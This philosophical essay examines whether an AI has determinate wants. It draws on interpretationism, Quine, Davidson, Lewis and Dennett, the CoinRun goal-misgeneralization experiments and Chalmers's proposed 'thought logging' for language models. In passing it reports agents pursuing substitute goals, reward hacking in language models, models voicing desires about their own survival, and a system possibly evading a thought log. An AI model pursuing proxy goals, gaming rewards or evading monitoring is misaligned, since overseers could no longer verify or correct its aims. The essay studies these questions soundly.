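# Interpretationism and whether there is a determinate fact about what an AI wants

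## What it would mean for an AI to want something

Interpretationism is a view in the philosophy of mind about what it takes to have beliefs and desires. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) formulates it as the claim that a system has such attitudes if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, the philosophers most closely associated with the view, wrote mainly about people. The view is also relevant to trained AI systems, because researchers routinely describe them as having goals, and two different descriptions might explain a system's behaviour equally well. If they do, there may be no single fact about what the system wants.

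An agent starts in cell 1 of a ten-cell corridor and walks right every time until it reaches cell 10, where there is a coin. One observer says the agent wants the coin, and another says it wants to reach the right-hand end. Both accounts fit every step anyone has seen it take.

### Policies, rewards, beliefs and desires

The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each possible action, in every situation. Here the policy might be "step right, whatever is in view". A policy covers situations that have never come up, so there is a fact about what the agent would do if someone moved the coin to cell 1, even though nobody has tried it.

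A *reward function* assigns a number to each step, such as 1 for a step onto the coin and 0 for any other. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, such as 1 for finishing with the coin and 0 for finishing without it. Engineers use such functions to train an agent, and observers later use them to represent what the trained agent is trying to achieve. The function used in training may differ from the one that represents the trained agent's aim. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the first the intended objective and the second the behavioural objective.

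*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. The agent might believe that the coin is in cell 10. Desire is harder to define on its own. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, for whom desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On this account, an agent that desires the coin and believes it is in cell 10 will walk right. Stalnaker likewise defines belief in terms of desire, so each definition depends on the other. A *goal ascription* is a statement of what a system wants, and it usually includes claims about what the system believes and how well it reasons, as in "it wants the coin, it can see where the coin is, and it rarely stumbles".

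### The CoinRun experiment

The corridor is a simplified version of CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents play levels they were not trained on. The agent starts at the far left, the coin is at the far right, and the agent dies if it touches an obstacle on the way.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on the game by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a neural network so that it earns more reward. The network received the pixels of the screen as input. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode, and nothing else earned any reward. Throughout training, the coin lay at the right end of the level, next to a wall. After 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, the agent finished levels competently. The researchers then put the coin in random reachable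 places. The agent still dodged enemies and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

An agent that only runs right will still hit many coins, so how strongly the result supports "ignored" depends on the baseline. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy would collect a coin it could not see, and their trained agent missed the coin less often than that policy would. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reran the experiment with a different baseline and 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a dummy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right. They attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill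 with monsters and lava, and show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Their explanation is plausible, but they support it with individual episodes rather than a count.

If the coin in the corridor moves from cell 10 to cell 5, an agent that starts in cell 1 will walk over it whichever of the two things it wants. To distinguish the two ascriptions, one has to start the agent in the middle and put the coin behind it.

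An agent that leaves the coin behind might be heading for a tall wall, for example, rather than the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time, which suggests that its goal was to move right rather than to reach the wall. But the network also had a critic, a component that estimates how much reward to expect from each state and helps to train the part that chooses the moves. The critic's estimates peaked just to the left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The two components therefore fit different goals, neither of which was the coin. Anyone who hopes to determine what the agent wants by looking inside the network will have to explain which component counts.

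*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the experiment more confidently than Langosco and colleagues do, saying that the agent "in fact" learns to go to the end of the level. That description fits an agent that runs straight through the end wall only if "the end" means whatever is furthest to the right. Langosco and colleagues grant that other objectives may explain the behaviour, and it is enough for their purposes that some plausible objective other than the coin explains it.

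### Follow-up experiments

Varying the coin's position during training makes agents much better at pursuing it. Langosco and colleagues found this when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why training can still leave an agent with a substitute goal when exceptions are rare. The paper calls a level non-distinguishing when every policy that is optimal for the substitute goal is also optimal for the intended one, as in the corridor with the coin in cell 10. Suppose distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, and training can stop at any policy that scores within ε of the best possible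 score, on a scale from 0 to 1. If α is no larger than ε, training could stop at a policy that pursues the substitute goal perfectly. With α at 1%, ignoring the coin lowers the score by at most 0.01, and training may never correct so small a loss. The proposed remedy is an adversary that keeps choosing the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the score it could have achieved. In grid-world tests, this reduced goal misgeneralization but did not always remove it. The method also requires a reward signal that is reliable on the levels where the two goals diverge.

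The problem also arises outside mazes and platform games. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals when both have the same optimal policies on all the training distributions. It proves that training in such an environment may yield an agent that pursues the unintended goal outside those distributions. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a case with language models. The right answer in the biased training set was always option A, and the resulting policy pursued that position.

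Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents can have stable preferences outside their training environment. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, most of them on one object and then on a second. They then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first. To test whether the choices were coherent, they gave each object a single score and used the difference between two scores to predict the probability of choosing one over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. After training on the second object, agents were still somewhat attracted to features of the first, so the latest reward function did not fully describe what they pursued.

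Coherent choices don't settle which goal an agent is pursuing. Brown and Young's agents tended to follow shape more than colour, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red diagonal line in 89% of 102 trials. Its training reward didn't cover gems or red lines, so neither choice was wrong by that standard.

### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

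Two ascriptions are *underdetermined* when the evidence in hand does not decide between them, though further evidence might. They are *indeterminate* when no fact of any kind decides between them. The difference shows up clearly in the rule for updating odds, which Langosco and colleagues use, in a slightly different form, to infer an agent's behavioural objective:

odds of "end" against "coin", after the behaviour = (probability of the behaviour given "end" ÷ probability of the behaviour given "coin") × odds beforehand

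While the coin stays in cell 10, both ascriptions give every run the same probability, so the ratio in brackets is 1 and a million more runs would not change the odds. Now suppose the agent starts in cell 6 with the coin in cell 1, and steps towards whatever it wants with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1. If it takes four steps right, away from the coin, the ratio is 0.9⁴ ÷ 0.1⁴, or 6,561. The earlier runs underdetermined what the agent wants, but this single run nearly settles it.

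But a third observer could say that the agent wants the coin and believes, whatever it sees, that the coin is in the last cell. This ascription makes the same predictions as "it wants the end", so the ratio between the two is 1 for every run in every arrangement of the corridor, including those nobody will ever build. If all the facts about wanting are facts about behaviour, nothing makes one ascription correct and the other incorrect.

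The third observer's story is far-fetched, but the preference for sane stories is a rule that interpreters bring with them, and no run of the agent forced it on them. One may also reply that the network either stores a belief about the coin or does not, in which case the tie was only underdetermination and we were looking at the wrong evidence. Whether a tie counts as indeterminacy therefore depends on which facts one admits, and philosophers disagree about that. W. V. O. Quine, who made the best-known case for indeterminacy, argued about translation and admitted only facts about observable behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* calls his scepticism constitutive, meaning that no further skill or instrument would help the translator, because there is nothing further to find out.

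Some ties are harmless because the tied interpretations describe the same goal. A reward function that gives 20 for the coin ranks policies exactly as one that gives 10 does, so no experiment on the agent's choices can distinguish them. The third observer's interpretation is more troublesome, because wanting the coin is different from wanting to reach the end of the corridor.

### Is there a fact about what the agent wants?

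Representational realists think there is a determinate fact about what an AI wants. On their view, an AI wants a coin if it has an internal representation of the coin that plays the right part in producing action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Belief* (2006) reports that most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the core of this view for belief. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, applies a version of it to language models.

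Interpretationists hold that what a system wants depends on its overall pattern of behaviour. On Dennett's test, quoted in Byrne's *Interpretivism*, a system really believes something if the belief occurs "in the best (most predictive) interpretation" of the system. If several interpretations tie for best, there may be no determinate fact about which attitudes the system has. Byrne notes that Dennett and Davidson both accept some indeterminacy of this sort.

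An instrumentalist treats talk of goals as a tool for prediction that does not have to be true. A fictionalist treats it as a useful story, like talk about what a character in a novel wants. Both would tell our observers to stop arguing and use whichever ascription is more convenient.

Eliminativists deny that people or machines have beliefs or desires, and expect a mature science to do without these terms. If they are right, every observer who attributes a desire to an AI is mistaken. A narrower view, which Lederman and Mahowald call bibliotechnism, denies that language models have beliefs or desires and treats the models as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press.

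Interpretationism does not require consciousness. Lederman and Mahowald stress that it does not require intelligence either, or any particular internal part that corresponds to a belief. Some other theories are more demanding, such as the hedonic theory, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss. On that theory, wanting something to be true means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true, so a system without feelings would presumably have no desires.

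Interpretationists do not have to find wants everywhere. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out, Dennett requires that attributing beliefs and desires to a system explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. The corridor agent is a doubtful case, because "it steps right" describes everything it does. The case is stronger for a CoinRun agent that avoids enemies on unfamiliar levels. Langosco and colleagues use a similar idea to calculate whether a system is goal-directed, comparing how probable its behaviour is if it pursues some goal with how probable it is if it follows an unoptimised rule. In a small grid world, movement that headed reliably for the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while movement that became random once it left a memorised path had a probability of 0.0674. The calculation helps determine whether a system has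 a goal, but it cannot distinguish between two goals that predict the same movements.

### Why the answer matters

Checking an AI system's goals presupposes that it has definite goals. In CoinRun the check worked because the experimenters had particular candidates in mind and could build levels where each candidate predicted different behaviour. If two auditors examine the same model and return different goals, a realist will conclude that at least one of them is wrong and should look harder, probably inside the network. An interpretationist has to allow that both may have done the job properly, in which case further testing will not bring them to agree. Researchers already dispute the choice of method for this reason. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that attempts to match a language model's internal features to beliefs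 and desires are too fragile unless researchers ground them in behaviour.

What an agent wants matters for more than predicting its conduct. If two ascriptions predict the same conduct and no test can separate them, an engineer who only needs predictions could probably ignore the difference. But the difference matters on the theories of wellbeing that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider, on which a subject fares well to the extent that its desires come true. Suppose the agent is in cell 10 and the coin is back in cell 1. If the agent wants to be at the right-hand end, it has what it wants. If it wants the coin and wrongly believes that the coin is in cell 10, it doesn't, even though it stands in the same cell either way.

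## Interpreting a mind from scratch and why the result may not be unique

The observers of the corridor agent assumed that it tells coins from cells much as they do, and that it might pursue things like coins or places. *Radical interpretation* is the attempt to work out a subject's beliefs, desires and meanings from its behaviour or physical make-up alone, without such assumptions. Quine, Davidson and David Lewis each described a version. They disagreed about what the interpreter may know at the start and which rules should select an interpretation, and how much indeterminacy remains depends largely on those choices.

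### Quine's translator

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a translator among speakers of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the translator's only evidence is speakers' readiness to assent to or dissent from a sentence. She points to another rabbit, asks "Gavagai?" and gets a yes, then points to an owl and gets a no. If whatever prompts the speaker to assent to "gavagai" would prompt the translator to assent to "there's a rabbit", the two sentences have the same *stimulus meaning* and she may pair them. The result is a manual that pairs the language's expressions with her own.

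Quine made two claims about such manuals. One, the *inscrutability of reference*, is that no fact settles what a speaker's individual words refer to. Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, so a translator who writes "undetached rabbit part" has the same support as one who writes "rabbit". Quine argued that we could not decide between them by pointing to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, because the speaker's phrase for "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". Philosophers still argue over whether such replies always work.

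Davidson gives a better argument for inscrutability that does not depend on Quine's rabbit example. Let "Rome" refer to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and let "is a city in Italy" be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is then true in exactly the same circumstances as before. One can shift the rest of the language to match, and since no sentence changes its truth value, no pattern of assent and dissent could reveal the shift.

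The *indeterminacy of translation* is the claim that two acceptable translation manuals can disagree about whole sentences, with one translating a sentence as something true and the other translating it as something false. Quine's best argument for it starts from two theories of the world, A and B, which agree on everything anyone could observe but differ in their theoretical sentences. Two translators both believe A. Each matches the speaker's observation sentences with her own, but one then credits the speaker with A and the other credits him with B. Their shared belief in A doesn't settle which translation is right, because it is compatible with both. Quine held that only physical facts could make one translation right, and he concluded that they don't, so there is no right translation. He didn't deny that people translate successfully, since a sensible translator can still pick "rabbit"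 because it makes conversation go more smoothly.

Noam Chomsky objected that the indeterminacy of translation is ordinary underdetermination. More than one theory fits the evidence in physics too, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables. Quine answered that adopting a physical theory settles what the physical facts are but still leaves translators free to choose between translations. That answer works only if no facts bear on translation except the speaker's dispositions to assent and dissent. Robert Kirk, whose objection the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, pointed out that anyone who accepts this, and accepts that those dispositions fit several translations, has already accepted indeterminacy without appealing to rival theories in physics. So Chomsky's objection stands until someone shows that the facts Quine left out, such as those about the speaker's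 brain, also leave the choice of translation open.

Quine was also writing about meaning. *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* quotes his later remark that the thought experiment was a critique of "the uncritical notion of meanings". His argument applies to wants only where an interpreter must use a subject's sentences to work out what it wants, so it does not apply to the corridor agent, which has no sentences to translate.

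### Davidson's interpreter

In essays of 1973 and 1974, Davidson gave the interpreter slightly richer evidence. She knows which sentences a speaker holds true and when. For example, she knows that he holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby. She has to use this evidence to build a theory that starts from a finite stock of assumptions about his words and gives the conditions under which each of his sentences is true. Byrne objects that holding a sentence true is already an attitude. Davidson thought that meaning must be open to public view, so by his own standards he should have started from movements and sounds.

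People hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe, so an interpreter has to work out both meaning and belief from which sentences a speaker holds true. Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*, the rule that an interpreter should prefer interpretations that make the speaker largely rational and right about the world. If it is raining, she assumes that the speaker believes it is raining and uses that belief to work out what his sentence means. The goal of Davidson's version is to make the speaker intelligible, which sometimes means attributing a mistake to him.

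Suppose a speaker often says "blue" of things that most people call green, such as emeralds. An interpreter can take her word "blue" to mean green and credit her with the true belief that emeralds are green, or take it to mean blue and credit her with the false belief that emeralds are blue. Both interpretations fit what she says, because the difference in belief offsets the difference in meaning. Davidson held that no fact determines which interpretation is correct.

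The same trade affects what she wants. Suppose she asks for "the blue stone" and takes an emerald from a tray that also holds a sapphire. On one interpretation she wanted a green stone and got it, while on the other she wanted a blue stone and was content with the wrong one.

In many versions of this story, charity favours one interpretation. If she calls grass, limes and emeralds "blue", we attribute far fewer errors to her by taking the word to mean green. If she calls grass "green" and only emeralds "blue", it makes more sense to interpret her as mistaken about emeralds. The case for a tie is strongest when her usage is inconsistent, because each interpretation then leaves something odd unexplained.

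Davidson compared rival interpretations to temperature scales, and did not conclude from them that there are no facts about meaning. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is also at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and the two reports don't conflict or make temperature unreal, as long as each person sticks to one scale. The comparison seems right for the shifted reference of "Rome", because a fixed rule converts one interpretation into the other, every sentence keeps its truth value, and nothing anyone cares about depends on the choice.

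The temperature comparison works less well for the emerald, because the two interpretations differ on whether the speaker is mistaken and whether she got the stone she wanted. Davidson's defenders could reply that "above 50 degrees" is likewise true of the room on one scale and false on the other. But people care about that number only as a measure of how warm the room is. They do care whether someone is mistaken or got what she wanted, and an interpretation is supposed to settle those questions. The comparison shows that a tie between interpretations needn't make the speaker's pattern of behaviour unreal, but it doesn't show that the tied interpretations state the same fact about her wants.

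### Lewis's six constraints

One may also doubt that an interpreter should be limited to ordinary observation. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* describes hypothetical creatures much like us but with the eyesight of bees. We would want to credit them with beliefs about ultraviolet colours, though we know of those colours only through optics. The paper argues that once the interpreter may use optics, there is no principled limit on what else the interpreter may use, and any fact could turn out to be relevant.

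In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who knows everything physical about a subject, Karl, including every particle in him, his whole history and what he would do in other circumstances. From this she has to derive Karl's beliefs and desires, expressed in both our language and Karl's, and the truth conditions of his sentences. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, and did not mean this as a practical task. Still, researchers who have a network's weights and can run it on any input are closer to the interpreter's position than anyone has been with a person. Lewis presupposed that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they want, so what Karl wants is indeterminate wherever the physical facts do not settle it.

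Six constraints select the interpretation, and Lewis drew them all from common sense about people. Charity requires that Karl believe and desire what he ought to by our lights, with allowance for errors that his evidence and training would have led us into as well. Rationalization requires that his attitudes give him good reasons for what he does, which Lewis spelled out as choosing an option with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by how probable Karl thinks they are. The other four concern language:

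- Karl should take part in a convention of speaking truthfully.
- His sentences should get their meanings from finite and fairly simple rules.
- His beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- His attitudes should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis preferred to work out Karl's attitudes first, by applying charity and rationalization to all his behaviour, and then to derive the meanings of his words. He thought Davidson relied too heavily on language, and suspected that Davidson's problem, taken alone, might be severely indeterminate even if the full problem has a fairly determinate solution. Lewis's order also suits a subject that does not speak, although the interpreter then has only charity and rationalization for choosing between interpretations.

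Charity counts heavily against the third observer of the corridor, who credited the agent with an unshakeable belief about where the coin is. An agent that has only ever found coins in cell 10 might reasonably expect to find one there. But if it formed beliefs in any way we would recognise as ours, it would give up that expectation once it could plainly see the coin in cell 1.

Charity gives much less guidance about desires. In its refined form, it requires that Karl share some basic values with us, from which his desires and ours would both follow, given our different beliefs. It is hard to see which human values bear on whether a small program should want a coin or a place. Lewis's constraints belong to a theory of persons, and he claimed only that almost every human being has an interpretation that satisfies them.

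He granted that some indeterminacy would remain. He thought it hopeless to deny that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not settle the meanings of their parts. He also accepted an indeterminacy of compromise, which arises when no interpretation fits every constraint and different ways of balancing them favour different interpretations. One of his examples was a compulsive thief with confused desires. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could fit all the constraints perfectly and still ascribe different attitudes. If anyone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

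Lewis called that position a credo, admitting that no proof could dislodge it. It is a reasonable bet for people, because most of us are more confident that people have definite wants than that any philosopher's list of constraints is complete. We don't have the same confidence that an artificial agent has definite wants. The credo also covers only perfect fits. An agent that usually leaves the coin but sometimes turns back for it fits neither goal perfectly, much like the thief, whose case Lewis had already conceded.

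Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, added that an interpretation has to suit the subject's kind as well as the subject. He compared Karl with a defective pocket calculator. If a hardware state generally amounts to having a particular number in register 17 in calculators of that model, it does so in a defective one too, even if the defect keeps the state from playing its usual role. Likewise, Karl might want fame because he is in the state that plays the role of wanting fame in most people.

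The kind that a trained network belongs to is less obvious. It might be grouped with its exact copies, or with every network that the same training procedure could have produced. An agent that ignores coins might be typical of one group but defective in the other. Lewis counted an unclear choice of kind as a further source of indeterminacy, and suggested two ways of speaking about a subject whose interpretations conflict. The first is to attribute to it only the attitudes that all the interpretations share, so the corridor agent wants to go right, at least as a means to something. The second, more daring way is to attribute every attitude found in any of the interpretations, so the agent wants both the coin and the end.

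### Dennett's real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends what he calls a mild realism about beliefs, and he accepts ties between interpretations more readily than Lewis did. He uses the example of a set of frames, each with 900 black or white dots, which a program prints as five black bars with varying amounts of random noise. Listing a frame's dots one by one takes 900 bits. Describing the frame as "five black bars, with the following exceptions" takes fewer if there are few exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. The noisiest frame has so many exceptions that describing it as five bars is no shorter than listing every dot, so he is inclined to deny that it contains the pattern, although the same program printed it.

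Beliefs and desires compress behaviour in a similar way. If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict that he will duck because he sees it coming and doesn't want to be hit. You could not predict this by tracing light to his eyes and signals along his nerves. Dennett also imagines a chess computer made of cells in the Game of Life, a grid on which one simple rule determines whether each cell is on or off at the next step. Someone could predict the computer's moves perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of cells, but asking which move is best is vastly quicker, though it risks an occasional error.

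Two patterns can compress the same data equally well. If each exception takes 10 bits to state, a 50-bit rule with 30 exceptions takes 350 bits in total, and so does a 150-bit rule with 20 exceptions. Both patterns are real, but different dots count as noise under each. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated rule with an error rate of perhaps 5%. Both get rich, and Dennett thinks there may be no grounds for saying that one is right and the other wrong.

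Brown, however, has found order in what Jones writes off as noise, so their patterns are compatible, as a detailed map is with a rough one. But observers who disagree about what an agent wants will often count opposite things as errors. If an agent sometimes turns back for the coin and sometimes runs on, one observer may say that it wants to reach the end and gets distracted, while another says that it wants the coin and often overlooks it. In *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, Brons develops Dennett's analogy into the view that different sentences can describe the same belief. That would make some ties between interpretations harmless, but not a tie between wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end.

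A tie in length may also be temporary. Suppose the simple rule keeps needing 30 exceptions for every new frame and the complicated rule keeps needing 20. After ten frames, the description using the simple rule is 3,050 bits long and the one using the complicated rule is 2,150. The tie after one frame was only underdetermination, and more data broke it. A tie lasts only if both descriptions fit new behaviour equally well, however much of it accumulates.

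Jones can reply that Brown works much harder for each prediction. Brown has to repeat that extra work for every bet, so more data will not remove it. Which pattern is better to use then depends on how much an error would matter to the person making the prediction and how quickly they have to make it.

### Does the interpreter help to make the facts?

If the best interpretation depends on who is using it, what an agent wants might depend on who is watching. Lewis avoids this because his interpreter is only a device. We can drop her and ask directly whether the physical facts and the constraints leave only one set of attitudes. Byrne observes that Quine's argument would be unaffected if his translator were God. But Byrne reads Dennett and Davidson as unable to do without the interpreter, because they hold that we can know a priori (without investigation) that someone believes something if and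 only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would judge that they do.

Defining beliefs and desires by what an ideal interpreter would attribute need not make them relative to whoever is interpreting. Byrne compares this account with the view that something is morally good if and only if an impartial observer would judge it good. On that view, someone from another society who disagrees with the impartial observer is wrong. The view can also define the observer as an idealised version of human beings as they actually are, so that the moral facts would have been the same even if our opinions had been different. But the ideal interpreter has beliefs herself, so the account of belief cannot explain what having a belief consists in. Byrne also says that when two interpretations are equally good, the ideal interpreter will judge it indeterminate whether the subject has the belief in question.

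Relativity is a more serious threat if the interpreter's own purposes help to select the interpretation, as Jones's and Brown's do. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* discusses an objection like this that the philosopher Robert Williams raised against Dennett. The objection is that each person's beliefs would be facts only relative to someone else's perspective, and that perspective would consist partly of attitudes that themselves need interpreting. The paper agrees that an observer's particular interests should not affect the interpretation. A lion's interests are very different from ours, and a correct interpretation of the lion should respect the lion's interests.

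The paper favours John Hawthorne's idea of giving the interpreter only an interest that every agent has. Anyone who is interested in whether it is raining is also interested in whether it is true that it is raining, so all agents have an interest in truth. This removes the relativity, but it does not break ties between interpretations that fit equally well, because a shared interest gives no interpreter a reason to prefer one of them.

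Lewis's version also depends partly on the observer. The principle of charity has us credit Karl with the desires he ought to have, and Lewis acknowledged that this means the desires he ought to have in our opinion, since we can only go by our own opinions. Interpreters with different values could therefore apply the same constraints to the same physical facts and ascribe different wants. Lewis could reply that "desire" is our concept and that such interpreters would be talking about something else. That reply may work for Martian interpreters, but people also disagree about values among themselves. Two auditors could agree on every physical fact about an agent and still disagree about what it wants, because they disagree about what would be worth wanting in its position.

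## Language models as subjects of interpretation

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, picking each according to these probabilities. Its developers have usually trained it further to give answers that people rate highly.

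An interpreter who can rerun a model, change one word of its input and read every weight is nearly in the position that Lewis imagined. But speech, which is some of our best evidence of what people want, is less useful for models. If a woman says she wants to go home, she probably does. A model trained on text by many people who wanted to go home could produce the same sentence whether or not it wants anything. What it says also depends on the prompt. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* notes that models express desires about their own survival "under certain prompting conditions", and a different prompt might lead them to express different desires.

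### The argument from new names

Lederman and Mahowald examine whether models have beliefs and desires by asking how a model's words could mean anything. They first defend bibliotechnism, the view that models have no such attitudes and only pass on what people have written. On this view, a model's words have meaning only as a photocopy's do. If a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because it traces back to an author who used it to refer to him.

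Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism can explain those too. The individual words trace back to the training text, and the way the model combines them depends on that text being intelligible, since a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. If a program that drew single words at random happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the combination would not depend on intelligible text in this way, and they would consider the sentence meaningless, like marks made by wind in sand.

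Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts about them. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but if nobody had called him that before, the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text. In a stronger version, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then uses those names to describe it.

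On a standard theory of names, which Saul Kripke developed, whoever introduces a name must intend to refer to something with it. A bibliotechnist therefore has to find a person who had the intention, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who rated the model's answers during training. But models without that training could probably do the task well enough too.
- The developers, who might have intended all the model's words to refer, much as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to refer to temperatures nobody has thought of. But if one team had built the model as a chatbot and another had built it to measure the probability of sentences, only the first team's model would produce meaningful names, which seems odd. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, nevertheless defends an account based on design intention.
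- The user who wrote the prompt. But a random generator could have produced the same prompt by chance, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- The reader. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising candidate, but a reader could also learn about the weather from a frog that croaked something like "rain" before wet days, and the frog would not be speaking English.

The puzzle disappears if models have intentions of their own, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the puzzle is some evidence that models have them. The evidence seems fairly weak, because the objections to the four candidates rest on intuitions about unusual cases, and someone who doubts that models' words mean anything may not share those intuitions. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for the view that most of what models write is meaningful but new names like "Marion Starlight" are not.

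None of this depends on interpretationism, which they use to explain how a model could have intentions at all. They judge how well a hypothesis explains behaviour by how accurate its predictions are, how wide a range of circumstances those predictions cover, and how easy they are to derive. Suppose a model is told that Lu is a professor of French history and, when asked what Lu is like, answers that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. One could in principle predict this answer from the weights, but it is far easier to do so by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history. The same criteria count against attributing beliefs to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, because treating it as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better.

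Lederman and Mahowald claim that if interpretationism is true, there is evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein study how models behave in games and find the behaviour suggestive but not decisive.

Even if both arguments succeed, they reveal little about what a model wants. A model could intend "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre because it wanted to please the user or to continue the text in a likely way, or for some other reason.

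### Thought logging

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a version of Lewis's project for machines, which he calls computational interpretation. The interpreter starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with any relevant facts about its environment, and works out its beliefs and goals. Chalmers would like researchers to build a *thought logging* system, which would take this information as input and produce a running list of the network's attitudes. In his example, the log of a chess program contains roughly these entries:

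- Goal: win the game.
- Judgement, held with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8: moving the queen to f8 will win.
- Goal: move the queen to f8.
- Action: move the queen to f8.

A fuller log would also record the reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms responsible for it.

Chalmers concedes that there are serious obstacles to such a log. It would have to be selective, because a system may have infinitely many beliefs. Anyone who believes p, for example, arguably also believes "p or q" for any q. Some facts about what a program will eventually do cannot be computed in general. A network's attitudes may depend on its surroundings as well as its internal states. When a model's answer to a question changes with the prompt, Chalmers suspects that it has no stable belief about the answer, though it may have beliefs relative to a context. He also expects that a sophisticated system could find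 ways to evade the log.

A network's goals are especially difficult to record. Researchers who trained a network to play the board game Othello used a *probe* to tell from its activity whether there was a black tile on a particular square. A probe is a classifier that learns from examples with known answers, and the researchers could get those answers by looking at the board. No similar source shows what a network wants, so somebody would have to settle how to ascribe goals before a probe for them could have answers to learn from.

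*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, raises an objection that would remain even if all the engineering worked. If interpretationism is true, several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well. In that case there may be no single sequence of attitudes for the log to record, and its contents will depend on the interpreter's prior choices. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or find constraints on ideal rationality or behaviour strict enough to leave only one set of attitudes. It sometimes describes the problem as a lack of evidence, but such underdetermination would show only that the log might be wrong. The objection must establish indeterminacy to show that there is nothing for the log to get right.

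Chalmers can reject interpretationism, because thought logging does not depend on it. He lists it among several theories of how a state gets its content, most of which, he says, rely on *information* (what the state correlates with) or *use* (what it causes). Suppose a rival log records that the chess program wants to lose and judges that moving the queen to f8 will lose. It predicts the same move as the original log. But if the activity that both logs record as a judgement occurs mainly when the program is about to win, the information principle implies that the judgement is about winning. The rival log is then mistaken, and we can show this without assuming that the program is rational.

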